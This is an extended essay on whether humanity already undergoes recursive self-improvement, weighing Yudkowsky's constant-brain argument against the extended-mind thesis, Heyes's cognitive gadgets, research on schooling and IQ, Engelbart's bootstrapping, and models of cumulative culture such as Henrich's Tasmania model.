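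Eurisko, Lenat's program from the 1980s, points the other way. It had rules for solving problems, rules for proposing new rules, and rules that could modify any of these, including themselves. Yudkowsky called it more recursive than either humans or natural selection, yet it ran out of useful changes, even with Lenat helping to weed out the bad ones. Humanity has kept improving for thousands of years without rewriting its cognitive level at all. Yudkowsky argues that Eurisko stalled because it started out far too weak, and that a system with human-level intelligence and the same access to itself would do much better. He may well be right, but then access to the cognitive level is worth little without enough intelligence to use it well.

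Hanson doubted that even a very intelligent designer would find big improvements all at once, and in 2010 compared minds to cities. New York's land is worth trillions of dollars because of how the city is organized, yet nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to suddenly produce a city far better than all the others. A city works well because people have got many interdependent details right. If minds are like this, changes to the cognitive level would be slow and piecemeal, much like changes to everything else. But the comparison assumes that there is no powerful general theory of minds to discover, and readers who don't already agree with Hanson have no particular reason to believe this.

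### Thinking with things outside the head

Even if the cognitive level is as important as Yudkowsky thinks, it might include more than neurons. Tyler complained that Yudkowsky was looking at the one part of the system that stays the same. People "soak" their brains in culture and add machinery to them, in Tyler's words, so anyone looking for self-improvement should consider brains, culture and machinery together.

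Philosophers had been arguing about this for a decade. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine three people who have to judge whether shapes on a screen will fit into sockets. One rotates the shapes mentally. Another can press a button that rotates them on the screen. A third, in the future, has a neural implant that rotates them as fast as the computer does. The implant seems to be part of that person's thinking. But the button and computer do the same job, and the only obvious difference is that they are outside the skull.

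Tetris players constantly choose between rotating a shape with a button and rotating it in their heads. The psychologists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio found that a 90-degree rotation takes about 300 milliseconds with the button, including the time to select the button, and about 1,000 mentally. They also found that players often rotate a shape to find out whether it fits, not only to put it in place. Clark and Chalmers generalize from such cases, arguing that when something outside the head does a job we would call thinking if it happened inside the head, it is part of the thinking.

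Clark and Chalmers apply this to memory with the example of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while Inga, whose memory is healthy, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled the address.

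If they are right, the claim that inventions don't change the thinking mechanism is doubtful. A better notebook would be a better memory, and people would have been changing parts of their cognitive level since they learned to write.

Clark and Chalmers discuss an objection that sounds a lot like Yudkowsky's view, that a person's real mind is the "Naked Mind", the abilities they carry everywhere, and that notebooks and calculators are optional extras. They accept that the brain is interesting in its own right, but think what matters is whether a resource is reliably available. Otto's notebook nearly always is, and brains aren't always available either, since people sleep and get drunk.

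Some critics of the argument say that the marks in a notebook have meaning only because people give it to them, while states of the brain have meaning of their own. Another objection is that someone could apply the principle in reverse and conclude that the implant is just a tool inside a skull. Choosing between the two directions requires already knowing whether minds can extend beyond the head. In a doctoral thesis on the debate, O'Regan concludes that the appeal to meaning can't settle whether outside objects are part of thinking or only make it possible, and that this line of debate has stagnated.

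The depth condition may not require settling whether Otto's notebook is part of his mind or an aid to it. Replacing it with a better one has the same effects on what Otto can do either way. So being inside the skull can't in itself make an improvement more powerful. If rewriting neurons or code is special, it must be because of what such changes do.

### Mental mechanisms that people learn

The Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes more directly challenges the claim that culture changes only what people do with their brains. Heyes thinks that culture changes both the ideas and techniques people think about, which Heyes calls the grist, and the mechanisms that do the thinking, which Heyes calls the mills.

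In *Précis of cognitive gadgets*, Heyes lists imitation, language and "mindreading" (working out what other people think and want) among the thinking mechanisms that culture built. A child starts with general mechanisms for learning. As the child grows up among other people, these mechanisms use what they pick up to build more specialized ones, which Heyes calls "gadgets". A new gadget begins with a change in how one person's mind develops, and others acquire it by learning from that person. Some gadgets, such as literacy, have spread widely, and others have died out.

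This theory also explains the gap between humans and chimpanzees differently. The publisher's summary of *Cognitive Gadgets* (Heyes, 2018) describes newborn humans' minds as only subtly different from those of newborn chimpanzees. Human babies are friendlier, for example, and pay attention to different things. In a lecture, Heyes said genetic evolution had "merely tweaked" the human mind. Yudkowsky uses the chimpanzee to show how much depends on neural circuitry, but an adult human differs from a chimpanzee both in genes and in having grown up in a human culture. If Heyes is right, culture accounts for much of the difference that Yudkowsky attributes to the evolved brain.

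Heyes imagines a catastrophe that leaves only a small, isolated group of people alive, a case in which the two views predict different outcomes. If specialized mechanisms such as mindreading are inborn, the group loses much of its knowledge, but its babies are still born with the full human mind. On Heyes's theory, the group could lose the mechanisms too, including its capacity for cultural evolution, according to a passage quoted in VoxEU's *Cognitive engineers, not choice architects*. Nobody can run this experiment, but it shows that Heyes thinks people inherit mechanisms for thinking from one another, as well as knowledge.

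Heyes's theory is controversial, and it is too early to treat it as established. One commentator on the summary called it "provocative but premature" and accused Heyes of picking favourable evidence and holding rival explanations to a higher standard. The dispute is partly about how much genes influence imitation and mindreading, what twin studies show about this, and how to interpret cultural differences in how children come to understand other minds.

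Yudkowsky could also accept most of Heyes's account and draw the line between knowledge and the thinking mechanism in a different place. In the 2008 discussion, a commenter pointed out that the brain rewires itself throughout life. People who are born blind and read braille, for instance, devote more of the brain to their fingers. Yudkowsky replied that by "constant brains" he meant brains whose procedures for adapting stay constant, even though the connections change. By this standard, Heyes's gadgets are products of the mechanism, and the mechanism is the inborn ability to build them.

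The commenter wasn't satisfied and reasonably asked how anyone knows that the brain has a fixed procedure for adapting. If there is such a procedure, Yudkowsky's first premise is compatible with Heyes's theory. But "how the brain works" then refers only to the most basic layer of learning, and much of what people ordinarily call thinking counts as knowledge instead.

Using Heyes's theory to show that humanity improves its own thinking mechanism raises a further difficulty. *Testing cognitive gadgets* (2019) argues that deliberate design has mattered more for technologies, practices and ideas than for mental mechanisms. People do sometimes set out to improve how others think, but on this view mental mechanisms owe more to cultural selection than to anyone's plan. This would still count as improving the thinking mechanism, but the process would look more like evolution than like an AI deciding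 to replace its memory algorithm.

### Hard cases

Writing closely matches Yudkowsky's example of an AI that rewrites itself, in which the AI looks for a better way to store, associate and retrieve memories. A clay tablet stores information, and an alphabetical index helps people retrieve it. People have also used writing to work out better ways of writing things down, which makes the process recursive.

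The difference is how much of one's thinking the improvement affects. When the AI replaces its memory algorithm, every later thought that uses memory uses the new one. Someone with a library benefits only when they look something up, and has to rely on their old memory to know what to look for. Otto is closer to the AI because he consults his notebook constantly. And if literacy is a mental mechanism, as Heyes believes, part of the improvement is inside the reader's head and doesn't depend on having a book. Writing therefore changes the thinking mechanism in some respects, but much less thoroughly than a change to the AI's memory would.

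Mathematical notation is harder to place on Yudkowsky's scale. Yudkowsky counts mathematics as metaknowledge, which doesn't change the cognitive level. But the method people learn at school for multiplying on paper is an algorithm, and it lets them do calculations they probably couldn't have done before. To multiply 47 by 36, they work out 47 × 6 = 282 and 47 × 30 = 1,410, then add these to get 1,692. They need to know only how to multiply single digits, carry and add, and the paper holds the intermediate results.

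A commenter in 2008 made the related point that a program is also data, and that someone who copies another person's actions is treating data as a program. So it isn't clear that knowledge and cognition are separate. Yudkowsky could say that the multiplication method runs on the brain as software runs on a processor, and that the processor hasn't changed. This is a reasonable distinction, but it would exclude an AI that wrote itself better software and kept the same processor. Yudkowsky clearly means to include that AI, so he has to compare the brain to some lower layer of the AI's software, one that people can't reach in themselves with their methods.

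Gene editing can change the brain's basic design. A commenter asked Yudkowsky whether a human who modified the genes that control how brains are built would count as the same kind of recursion with a longer cycle. Yudkowsky expected slow returns, because people know very little about how genes affect brains and the brain is a messy starting point. Each round also takes about eighteen years, since the children have to grow up. If the next generation had an average IQ of 140 on the current scale, the effect on society might be almost inconceivable, but Yudkowsky said this would not be an intelligence explosion or "the kind of feedback loop I'm talking about".

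Another commenter thought that eighteen years hardly mattered if each generation gained 5 percent in insight over the last. That would be exponential growth, but insight would take about 250 years to double. Yudkowsky agreed that humanity would probably take this path if other technologies weren't going to arrive much sooner.

The forum post *The first AI probably won't be very smart* uses genes to argue against self-improving AI. Anyone can buy a copy of their genome for a few thousand dollars, but having the code isn't enough to know how to improve it. This supports Yudkowsky's reason for expecting slow returns from gene editing and also applies to an AI that can read its own code without understanding it.

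Yudkowsky excludes gene editing because the loop would be slow and its returns small, not because it lacks depth. Editing these genes changes the process that builds brains, which puts it at the top of the five levels. If future people did this repeatedly, and each generation became better at it, humanity would meet the depth condition, though it might fail a separate requirement of speed.

Brain-computer interfaces raise a similar problem. In a short talk written in 2007, Yudkowsky said that using technology to improve intelligence "closes the loop", and gave the example of people using such interfaces to design better ones, which then help them design the next generation. He called an AI that rewrites its source code only the "purest case". But an interface could add something to the brain without changing the brain's own circuitry, as the implant does in the rotation example. If a computer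 connected to the brain can close the loop, it's hard to see why a computer on a desk never could. The connected computer might well improve intelligence far more, but that is a difference of degree, which would have to be measured.

The last case is a neural network that, like AlphaZero, changes its weights but not its architecture or learning procedure. Suppose it produces its own practice problems, trains on them, and gets better at producing useful ones. Has it improved its thinking mechanism?

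By the standard that Yudkowsky applied to the brain, training doesn't change a neural network's thinking mechanism. If a brain stays "constant" when the connections between its neurons change, then a network stays constant when its weights change. But this is an odd thing to say about a network that began with random weights and could do nothing useful before training, since nearly everything it does when it solves a problem depends on the weights. Someone who counts the weights as part of the network's thinking mechanism, however, has to explain why the connections a person forms by learning are not part of that person's thinking mechanism.

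One possible explanation is that an AI could have more control over how it changes. It might learn to identify which weights produce a particular weakness and change only those, whereas a person can only practise and hope that the right connections change. This would be a real difference, but a network that improves by ordinary training, without understanding its own weights, would then be in much the same position as a student.

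### Which premise carries the weight

The least doubtful premise in the constant-brain argument is that brains have changed little in ten thousand years, but that premise alone doesn't exclude humanity from recursive self-improvement. Heyes and the extended-mind argument give reasons to doubt another premise, that inventions leave the thinking mechanism unchanged. Yudkowsky can defend that premise by defining the mechanism as only the brain's inborn procedures for learning. Hanson could accept both premises and still ask why they matter.

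The argument depends on the premise that only rewriting the cognitive level makes self-improvement recursive. If that is a definition, and the cognitive level means those inborn procedures, it does exclude humanity so far. But then the conclusion is only that people haven't redesigned their inborn ability to learn, which Tyler and Hanson never denied. The premise is more interesting as a claim that improving the basic mechanism leads to further improvements in a way that better knowledge and tools cannot, but Yudkowsky's comparisons with chimpanzees and early AI programs don't establish this. Testing it would require knowing how much an ordinary human brain can gain from schooling and tools, and whether those gains help people produce further ones.

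## What schooling and tools do to human minds

People who spend longer at school score higher on intelligence tests. This doesn't show that school makes anyone better at thinking, because children who are good at the tests tend to stay in school longer. Researchers can't assign children to extra years of school at random, so they look for cases in which something other than ability determines how long a child stays, such as a new law or the child's date of birth.

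In *How much does education improve intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) pooled 28 studies covering 615,812 people. The studies used three methods. The gains in the table are in IQ points, on a scale where the average is 100 and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

| Method | Who the studies compare | Gain per extra year | Average age at the later test |
|---|---|---|---|
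| Earlier test | People with similar early scores but different amounts of education | 1.2 | 63 |
| Change in the law | People who did and didn't have to stay at school longer | 2.1 | 48 |
| Entry cutoff | Children born on either side of the cutoff date for starting school | 5.2 | 10 |

Norway raised compulsory schooling by two years, starting at different times in different municipalities. When the army later tested the young men, each extra year of school had added about 3.7 IQ points. In a study of over 12,000 Israeli children that used the school-entry age cutoff to separate the effects of schooling and age, a year of school raised test scores about twice as much as a year of age.

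Some of the gain lasts. Studies that use an earlier test estimate the gain at 2.2 points per year of education for people tested at 18, but only 0.5 for those tested at 83. Studies of changes in the law show no clear decline with age. Nobody seems to have followed the children in the cutoff studies into adulthood, so the largest figure in the table provides the least evidence about lasting effects.

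*A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* identifies a different problem with the smallest figure, and questions whether higher education raises intelligence at all. Childhood tests are imperfect, so two people with the same score can differ in ability. If the more able person is more likely to go to university, comparing their later scores makes an existing difference look like an effect of university.

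Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study of whether the gains add up from year to year, and they thought the gains might eventually level off. Ten years of school therefore can't be assumed to add 34 points, ten times the overall average of 3.4. The table doesn't resolve this either, because the cutoff studies tested children while they were still at school, often on reading and arithmetic, where the gain was 6.2 points, compared with 3.8 on other tests.

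### Better thinking or better skills

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarize this pattern as a general ability, *g*. If school raised *g*, pupils should improve at nearly everything that takes thought, whereas if it taught only separate skills, they might improve at vocabulary but not at puzzles.

Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, used data on 1,091 people from a Scottish cohort born in 1936. Most had taken an intelligence test at 11, and they took ten varied tests at about 70. The researchers examined whether those with more schooling had improved more through general cognitive ability (*g*), through particular skills, or through both. The explanation based on particular skills alone fitted best. Schooling was directly linked to scores on seven of the tests, most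 strongly to one of verbal memory. The other three all involved holding a sequence in mind, such as repeating digits backwards.

In contrast, *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) found that schooling improved working memory, reasoning and knowledge in 6,567 children aged 9 to 11. Perhaps the effect on working memory disappears by age 70. The studies may also disagree because the Scottish one couldn't separate the effects of schooling from those of whatever keeps people in education.

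Training programmes test more directly whether practice at one kind of thinking improves others. In 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme pooled 145 comparisons from studies of working-memory training. People got better at tasks similar to those they had practised, but there was no convincing evidence that they improved more in reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic than people who had done some other activity. A 2019 analysis by Giovanni Sala and colleagues also covered chess, music and video games. They estimated the average effect on unrelated abilities to be zero after correcting for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results.

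These results make it unlikely that school strengthens the mind the way exercise strengthens a muscle. But a skill doesn't have to transfer to be widely useful. Reading is a specific skill that lets people learn chemistry, law or plumbing from a book. It improves the ability to learn because so much other learning uses it, whether or not it raises *g*.

Learning to read also changes how the brain responds to what people see and hear. In 2010 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues scanned 63 adults, of whom 10 could not read, 22 had learned as adults and 31 had learned as children. In those who could read, written text produced more activity in a region on the left side of the brain that helps recognize what people see. Their responses to speech were also stronger, and responses to faces in that region were slightly weaker. Most of these differences appeared even in people who had learned as adults.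 The study compared different people rather than following the same people as they learned to read, so other differences between their lives may have contributed. Still, it fits Heyes's view of literacy as a mechanism that people acquire from their culture.

An extra year of school for people who can already read seems to leave no such mark on the brain's large-scale structure. In 1972 Britain raised the school leaving age from 15 to 16 for people born on or after 1 September 1957. In *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure*, Judd and Kievit (2025) examined brain scans taken decades later, with around 5,000 people born close to the cutoff in a typical comparison. They found no effect on the brain's volume, the thickness or surface area of its cortex, its white matter, or any of the smaller regions they checked.

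The result is less decisive than the size of the sample suggests. Only about 10 percent of these volunteers would have left school at 15 under the old law, so the new law gave few of them an extra year of school. The scans also measured brain structure, whereas Dehaene's team measured activity, and brains that have learned different things might look the same on a structural scan.

Better-educated people have slightly larger brain regions involved in memory, but school may not have enlarged them. *Reevaluating the Role of Education in Cognitive Decline and Brain Aging*, a study covering 33 countries, found that education is more strongly related to the space inside the skull, which reaches its full size in childhood and probably doesn't depend on schooling.

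### A century of rising scores, and a fall

Average IQ scores rose through most of the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, a meta-analysis of almost four million people in 31 countries, put the rise at 0.28 points a year between 1909 and 2013, or about 29 points in total. An average person from 1909 would therefore score about 71 by 2013 standards, low enough today to suggest a possible intellectual disability. Hardly anyone believes this describes the average adult of 1909, so the scores must partly reflect something narrower than intelligence in the everyday sense.

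The gains were largest on tests of reasoning that need little outside knowledge, at 0.41 points a year, and were about half that on tests of acquired knowledge such as vocabulary. This would be surprising if schools had only taught more facts. But children might also have become more used to abstract puzzles and better at taking tests.

*Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (2004) explains that a rise in scores shows a rise in the underlying ability only if the test measures that ability in the same way in both generations. If every child learned a trick for solving pattern puzzles, for instance, scores on the puzzles would rise but would no longer be comparable across generations.

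Norway's armed forces have given conscripts the same test since 1954, with sections on patterns, words and mathematics. *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal* (Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree, 2025) found that scores generally rose until 1993, mainly because conscripts got better at patterns. The later decline was mostly in words and mathematics. Neither trend reflected a change in general ability. In Austria, *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that scores rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between different abilities weakened, possibly because people were specializing more.

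The improvements may still have been valuable. A country of specialists could solve more problems than a country of generalists even if nobody in it had a higher *g*. But the Flynn effect is poor evidence that each generation has had a better general-purpose mind than the one before.

The fall in Norwegian scores also shows that such gains can be lost. *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (Bratsberg, 2019) describes a study of nearly all Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991. Average scores rose for men born up to 1975 and then declined for those born later. Some researchers had suggested that the population's genes for intelligence were getting worse because less able parents were having more children. The study tested this by comparing brothers. Brothers get their genes from the same two parents, so there is no reason for the younger one's to be systematically worse.

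Brothers' scores rose and fell too. After the researchers adjusted for birth order, for the tendency of a very high scorer's brothers to score closer to the average, and for low scorers missing from later data, the trend within families matched the trend between them. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018) concludes that something in the environment must have produced both the rise and the fall, but doesn't identify what it was.

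*Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* mentions one possible explanation, that people now rely on digital tools for calculations and that the vocabulary tests are out of date. If so, some of the fall would be a side effect of better tools, and some would mostly reflect outdated tests rather than a loss of ability. This explanation works less well for Germany, where Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*, found a decline in reasoning with patterns on tests that still measured the same thing in the later years.

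### Why compounding is the crux

Suppose school adds 20 points to every child's score. Each generation then scores 20 points higher than it would have without school, but only the first scores higher than its parents did. For the gains to compound, the 20 points would have to help the first generation find a way to give its children 22, and the 22 would have to help those children find a way to give the next generation even more.

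Improvements to individual minds don't accumulate by themselves, because every child has to learn from scratch. The child of two professors is born unable to read and can learn what they know only by being taught. Other children can learn it only if schools, books or other people pass it on. A trained adult mind lasts a few decades at most, so any improvement that continues for centuries has to be in the methods and materials used to train minds.

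Some feedback can happen within a single life. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* used genetic differences between people to estimate how education and intelligence affect each other. An extra 3.6 years of education, which is one standard deviation, raised intelligence by 0.57 standard deviations, and the effect in the other direction was of similar size. That gain in intelligence would then lead to a further 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.32 standard deviations of education, or a little over a year. Each further round would add about a third as much as the one before, so the total increase in education would settle at about one and a half times the original increase.

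This calculation is rough, since the study's estimates may already include some of the feedback, but it puts the multiplication factor well below 1. Education and intelligence reinforce each other in an individual, but the gains soon level off, as the pianist's learning time does at eight days.

There is no comparable estimate for the loop between generations. If better-educated adults kept finding better ways to educate children, one might expect test scores to rise faster over time. Instead, they have risen more slowly in recent decades, and in some countries they have fallen. That counts against a strong loop in test-taking ability, but IQ scores are a poor way to detect one. They measure where someone stands relative to other people, so a score of 110 doesn't mean 10 percent more intelligence than a score of 100.

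Test scores also leave out most of what schools pass on. A seventeen-year-old who learns calculus can start with methods that took mathematicians many lifetimes to work out, and may invent better ones without having a higher IQ than a pupil of 1600. This satisfies the loop condition, but not the depth condition if that refers to the brain's inborn way of learning.

### With the tool and without it

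Tools make improvement hard to measure in a way that schooling mostly doesn't, because a person can do better with a tool but worse once it is taken away. In a field experiment published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students who practised with an ordinary AI chatbot solved 48 percent more of the practice problems correctly than students without one. When they later took an exam without it, they scored 17 percent lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints designed by teachers improved practice results even more and largely avoided the loss. The experiment did not test whether students became better at learning.

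An exam taken without the tool measures what the student can do alone. That is the right measure if the goal is to improve the student, but Douglas Engelbart's goal was to improve the person and the tools together.

### Engelbart's plan

Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, argued that nobody tackles complicated problems with inborn abilities alone. Someone with the same basic abilities as a modern city-dweller, but without the background, couldn't drive through traffic or request a library book. A shepherd who can count needs to remember only the number 27, while one who can't has to remember what each of the 27 sheep looks like. Engelbart grouped the things that extend people's abilities under four headings:

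- **Artefacts** are physical objects, including those for handling symbols, such as pencils and computers.
- **Language** includes the concepts into which people divide the world and the symbols they attach to them.
- **Methodology** covers the procedures and strategies people use to organize their work.
- **Training** makes people skilled enough to use the other three.

Engelbart used the term H-LAM/T system for a human together with the language, artefacts and methodology in which he is trained. He planned to redesign it as a single system, because a change in one part could make changes worthwhile in the others.

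Engelbart's main example was an imaginary writing machine that could copy passages from old drafts into new ones. At first it would only save typing. But a writer who can rearrange a draft quickly can begin with a disorderly one, follow more complicated trains of thought, and keep files that would otherwise be too much trouble to maintain. These new habits would make further tools useful. Engelbart expected one such improvement to set off a long chain of others.

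Engelbart's group also tied a pencil to a brick and wrote with it, which was slow, tiring and imprecise. Engelbart suggested that if people had never had anything better to write with, they would have kept fewer records and written down fewer long calculations and arguments, and their society would have developed differently. The experiment shows only that a pencil tied to a brick is hard to write with. The rest is a hypothesis that the means people have for handling symbols outside their heads affect both their language and how well they can think.

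Engelbart was willing to call the goal "intelligence amplification", but he meant that the whole system would become more intelligent, not that "native human intelligence" would increase. In this sense, he wrote, the development of artificial intelligence "has been going on for centuries".

The plan was recursive because the people building the new tools would also be the first to use them, which Engelbart called bootstrapping. A Stanford Research Institute report to NASA describes this as the laboratory's basic strategy. *A Lifetime Pursuit*, Christina Engelbart's history of her father's work, describes how the team kept the source code of its main system, NLS, in NLS itself, linked to designs, bug reports and users' comments. The laboratory had 47 people at its peak, and by the early 1970s its staff used most of the system's now-familiar features every day.

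### Was it recursive enough?

In the debate volume by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson treats Engelbart's laboratory as the closest real case to UberTool, an imaginary company that improves its own tools until it can dominate most industries. He starts from cycles in which one kind of tool helps improve a second, the second a third, and the third the first. Such tools should improve fastest when the cycle is short and each tool helps the next a lot. Computers seemed ideal for this, and Engelbart had understood that years before most people. Hanson asked why a small group of AIs should be expected to overtake the rest of the world when even Engelbart's team came nowhere near doing so.

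Engelbart's experiment ended partly because nobody would keep paying for it, so it can't show how far the tools would eventually have taken his team. He had already lost most of the funding when, according to Christina Engelbart, the institute sold the commercial rights to NLS to a company called Tymshare in 1977, and the laboratory moved there the next year. Tymshare wanted a product and cut the work on bootstrapping, while several good researchers went to Xerox PARC, another computer laboratory. Hanson's judgement that the tools hadn't made the team radically productive is an impression, unsupported by measurements.

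Yudkowsky thought the plan would have failed anyway, because the loop would not have improved most of the work. He argued that Engelbart underestimated how much thinking happens in parts of the brain that people can't observe. Suppose Engelbart expected a word processor to make writers 20 percent more productive, but overestimated by a factor of ten how much of their effort goes into dealing with the typewriter. The real gain would be 2 percent. The rest of the effort goes into coming up with good arguments and sentences, which cut-and-paste doesn't help with.

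Hanson asked whether an office worker with modern computers was really only 10 percent more productive than one in 1950, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that what matters is whether the first gain makes a second one easier to get, not how large the first one is. A tool might bring a large gain only once, like the program that speeds up its own source code and soon can't speed it up any further.

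The other difficulty was that Engelbart's team was small compared with the outside world and depended on it for most of its progress. Suppose a 50 percent gain in productivity leads to another 10 percent and then another 1 percent. The team ends up about two-thirds more productive, which is a large gain but not enough to outpace a world with a thousand times as many people. And if a team produces only 1 percent of the advances it uses, making it 50 percent more productive speeds up its overall progress by just 0.5 percent. Engelbart's team could improve its software, but it still had to wait for other people to make better chips.

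The second argument seems stronger than the first. It needs only the fact that a laboratory of 47 people was a tiny part of the computer industry. The first depends on how much thinking can be done with symbols outside the head, and Yudkowsky made up his figures to illustrate the point. He also admits to reading "heavily between the lines" of a single paper by Engelbart. The studies of mental training support him insofar as they show that practice at one task rarely improves thinking in general. But Engelbart wasn't relying on that kind of transfer. A writer could keep using the machine, so the test would be whether the writer and the machine together produced better ideas.

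Yudkowsky grants that Engelbart succeeded in one respect, since computer mice did "take over the world". But they spread slowly, as part of ordinary economic growth, and most of the people who used the team's ideas to build better computers had never worked in its laboratory. Engelbart wanted the loop to run inside one team, but it ran through an entire industry, so whether it was *self*-improvement depends on whether all those people count as one system.

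## Whether humanity counts as one self-improving system

The work of Engelbart and the people who built on his ideas counts as self-improvement if they all belong to one system, but not if they were many separate people improving one another's tools.

Without a unit condition, almost anything whose growth leads to more growth would qualify. Chollet's examples of recursive loops include personal investing, since money makes more money, and military empires, which use what they conquer to conquer more. Yudkowsky replied, in a piece MIRI published, that the world is full of self-improving systems if any positive feedback loop counts.

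Humanity more plausibly counts as one system than a list of investors does, because people learn from one another and from people who died long ago. Researchers call the result cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and techniques that people pass on and improve over generations, beyond what one person could invent alone.

### The ratchet

In the 1990s the psychologist Michael Tomasello compared human culture to a ratchet, a device that lets a cog turn in only one direction. Someone invents a crude version of a tool and others copy it, perhaps without changing it for many generations. Then someone improves it and people copy the improved version, so nobody has to go back to the beginning.

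Researchers have since used the term in so many ways that Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, set out to find what the definitions share. They settled on four core criteria:

1. An individual or group changes what it does or makes.
2. Others learn the change.
3. The change improves performance.
4. The first three steps repeat, so that performance improves again and again.

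Homing pigeons meet all four. In an experiment by Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro, one pigeon learned a route home over 12 flights and then flew it 12 times with an inexperienced partner. The researchers then replaced the more experienced bird with a new one and repeated this for five "generations". The final routes were shorter than those of single birds or unchanging pairs that had flown just as often.

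But a pigeon that inherits a shorter route doesn't get any better at finding shorter routes. Improvement also stops once the birds reach the single best route. So culture can be cumulative without meeting the loop condition.

Mesoudi and Thornton add five extended criteria, which nobody had then observed in other animals. Some skills depend on earlier ones, as calculus does on arithmetic. Traditions split into separate lines, and people combine ideas from different lines. People also find new uses for old inventions, as when shipbuilders made rudders with iron hinges first designed for castle doors. Finally, culture creates new things to be good at, such as designing car tyres once there are cars.

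These processes look much more like a loop, because every invention can become part of later ones. In some models that allow recombination, the number of inventions grows exponentially. But the more a culture accumulates, the more each newcomer has to learn before adding anything, and other models suggest that this could slow the whole process down. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* similarly distinguishes improving techniques that use familiar natural phenomena from finding new phenomena to use, and attributes the unmatched diversity of human culture to the second process.

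### Tasmania, the Pacific and the laboratory

If sharing knowledge is what makes people one system, it should matter when a group is cut off. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich published a model of how this could happen. Each generation tries to copy its most skilled member. Most learners fall short, but a few do better through luck or a fortunate mistake, and the best of them becomes the teacher of the next generation. A large population is more likely to contain someone who beats the old master. The average change in skill per generation is

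−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

where α is how far copying typically falls short, β is how much learners' results vary, and *N* is the number of people who share what they know. Suppose α is 7 and β is 1. With 4,000 people, skill rises by about 1.9 units per generation. With 300 it falls by about 0.7. The break-even population is roughly 616.

In this equation, becoming more skilled does not speed up later gains. The 4,000 people gain the same 1.9 units every generation as long as α, β and *N* stay the same. Improvement would be recursive only if the skills changed one of these quantities, for example if people invented writing and copied more accurately, or invented farming and could feed more people.

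Rising seas separated Tasmania from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, and the archaeologist Rhys Jones argued that its inhabitants' technology slowly declined afterwards. Henrich proposed that the decline happened because too few people remained in contact to keep up the more difficult skills.

This became a standard example, but the evidence for it is weak. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, note that bone points are the only kind of artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that this happened about 4,000 years ago, thousands of years after the sea rose. Making a bone point means breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making seaworthy bark canoes, woven baskets and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make.

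Vaesen and colleagues also dispute the model's assumptions. If people learn only from their parents, or copy whatever most people do, population size has no such effect on skill. A group that loses its best teachers might also practise more to compensate.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied later that year in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. They left the Tasmanian evidence for another paper and defended the model. If learners copy their parents most of the time and the most skilled person only occasionally, the right-hand side of the equation shrinks by the same fraction throughout, so change is slower but the break-even population stays the same. They cite hunters and healers in several small societies who learn the basics at home and then seek out experts. That seems a good answer to the objection about parents, though it doesn't answer the criticism of the Tasmanian evidence.

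The Pacific islands are a better test, because researchers have some idea of how much contact the islanders had with one another. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing tools of ten island groups around the time of early European contact, counting the kinds of tool and the working parts in each. According to the journalist Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef scored 1 and a crab trap with a baited lever scored 16. Larger populations had more kinds of tool and more complicated ones. Malekula had about 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tool. Hawaii had about 250 times as many people (275,000) and between five and six times as many kinds of tool (71).

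Ten cases is a small sample, and Kline and Boyd did not control for larger societies having more specialists. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside another explanation, and only two supported population size. One was Kline and Boyd's. The other was *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), by Mark Collard, who is one of the critics, Ruttle and colleagues. It found the predicted effect in 40 groups of farmers and herders. The evidence is weaker for hunter-gatherers. According to *Expanding the causal menu*, the risk of food running out predicts their toolkits better than population density does.

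Henrich and colleagues say that many of these tests counted the wrong people. The theory is about how many people share information, and a census of one band of hunters leaves out the neighbours they learn from. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because any failed test can be blamed on contacts that nobody measured.

In a laboratory experiment, Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) put people into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 to play a computer game. All of them saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a fishing net, which was harder to make but brought a bigger reward. They could then see how well others in their group were doing and copy anyone they chose. Larger groups improved their tools more often and were more likely to keep both. Small groups often lost the ability to make the net and made arrowheads instead.

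Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) varied the number of teachers instead. In one experiment, people reproduced a picture with unfamiliar software, and each person could learn from either one or five members of the previous "generation". Over ten generations, the groups with five teachers per person improved steadily, while those with one didn't improve. A second experiment began with people trained to tie difficult knots. Skill declined in both conditions, but faster and further with one teacher than with five.

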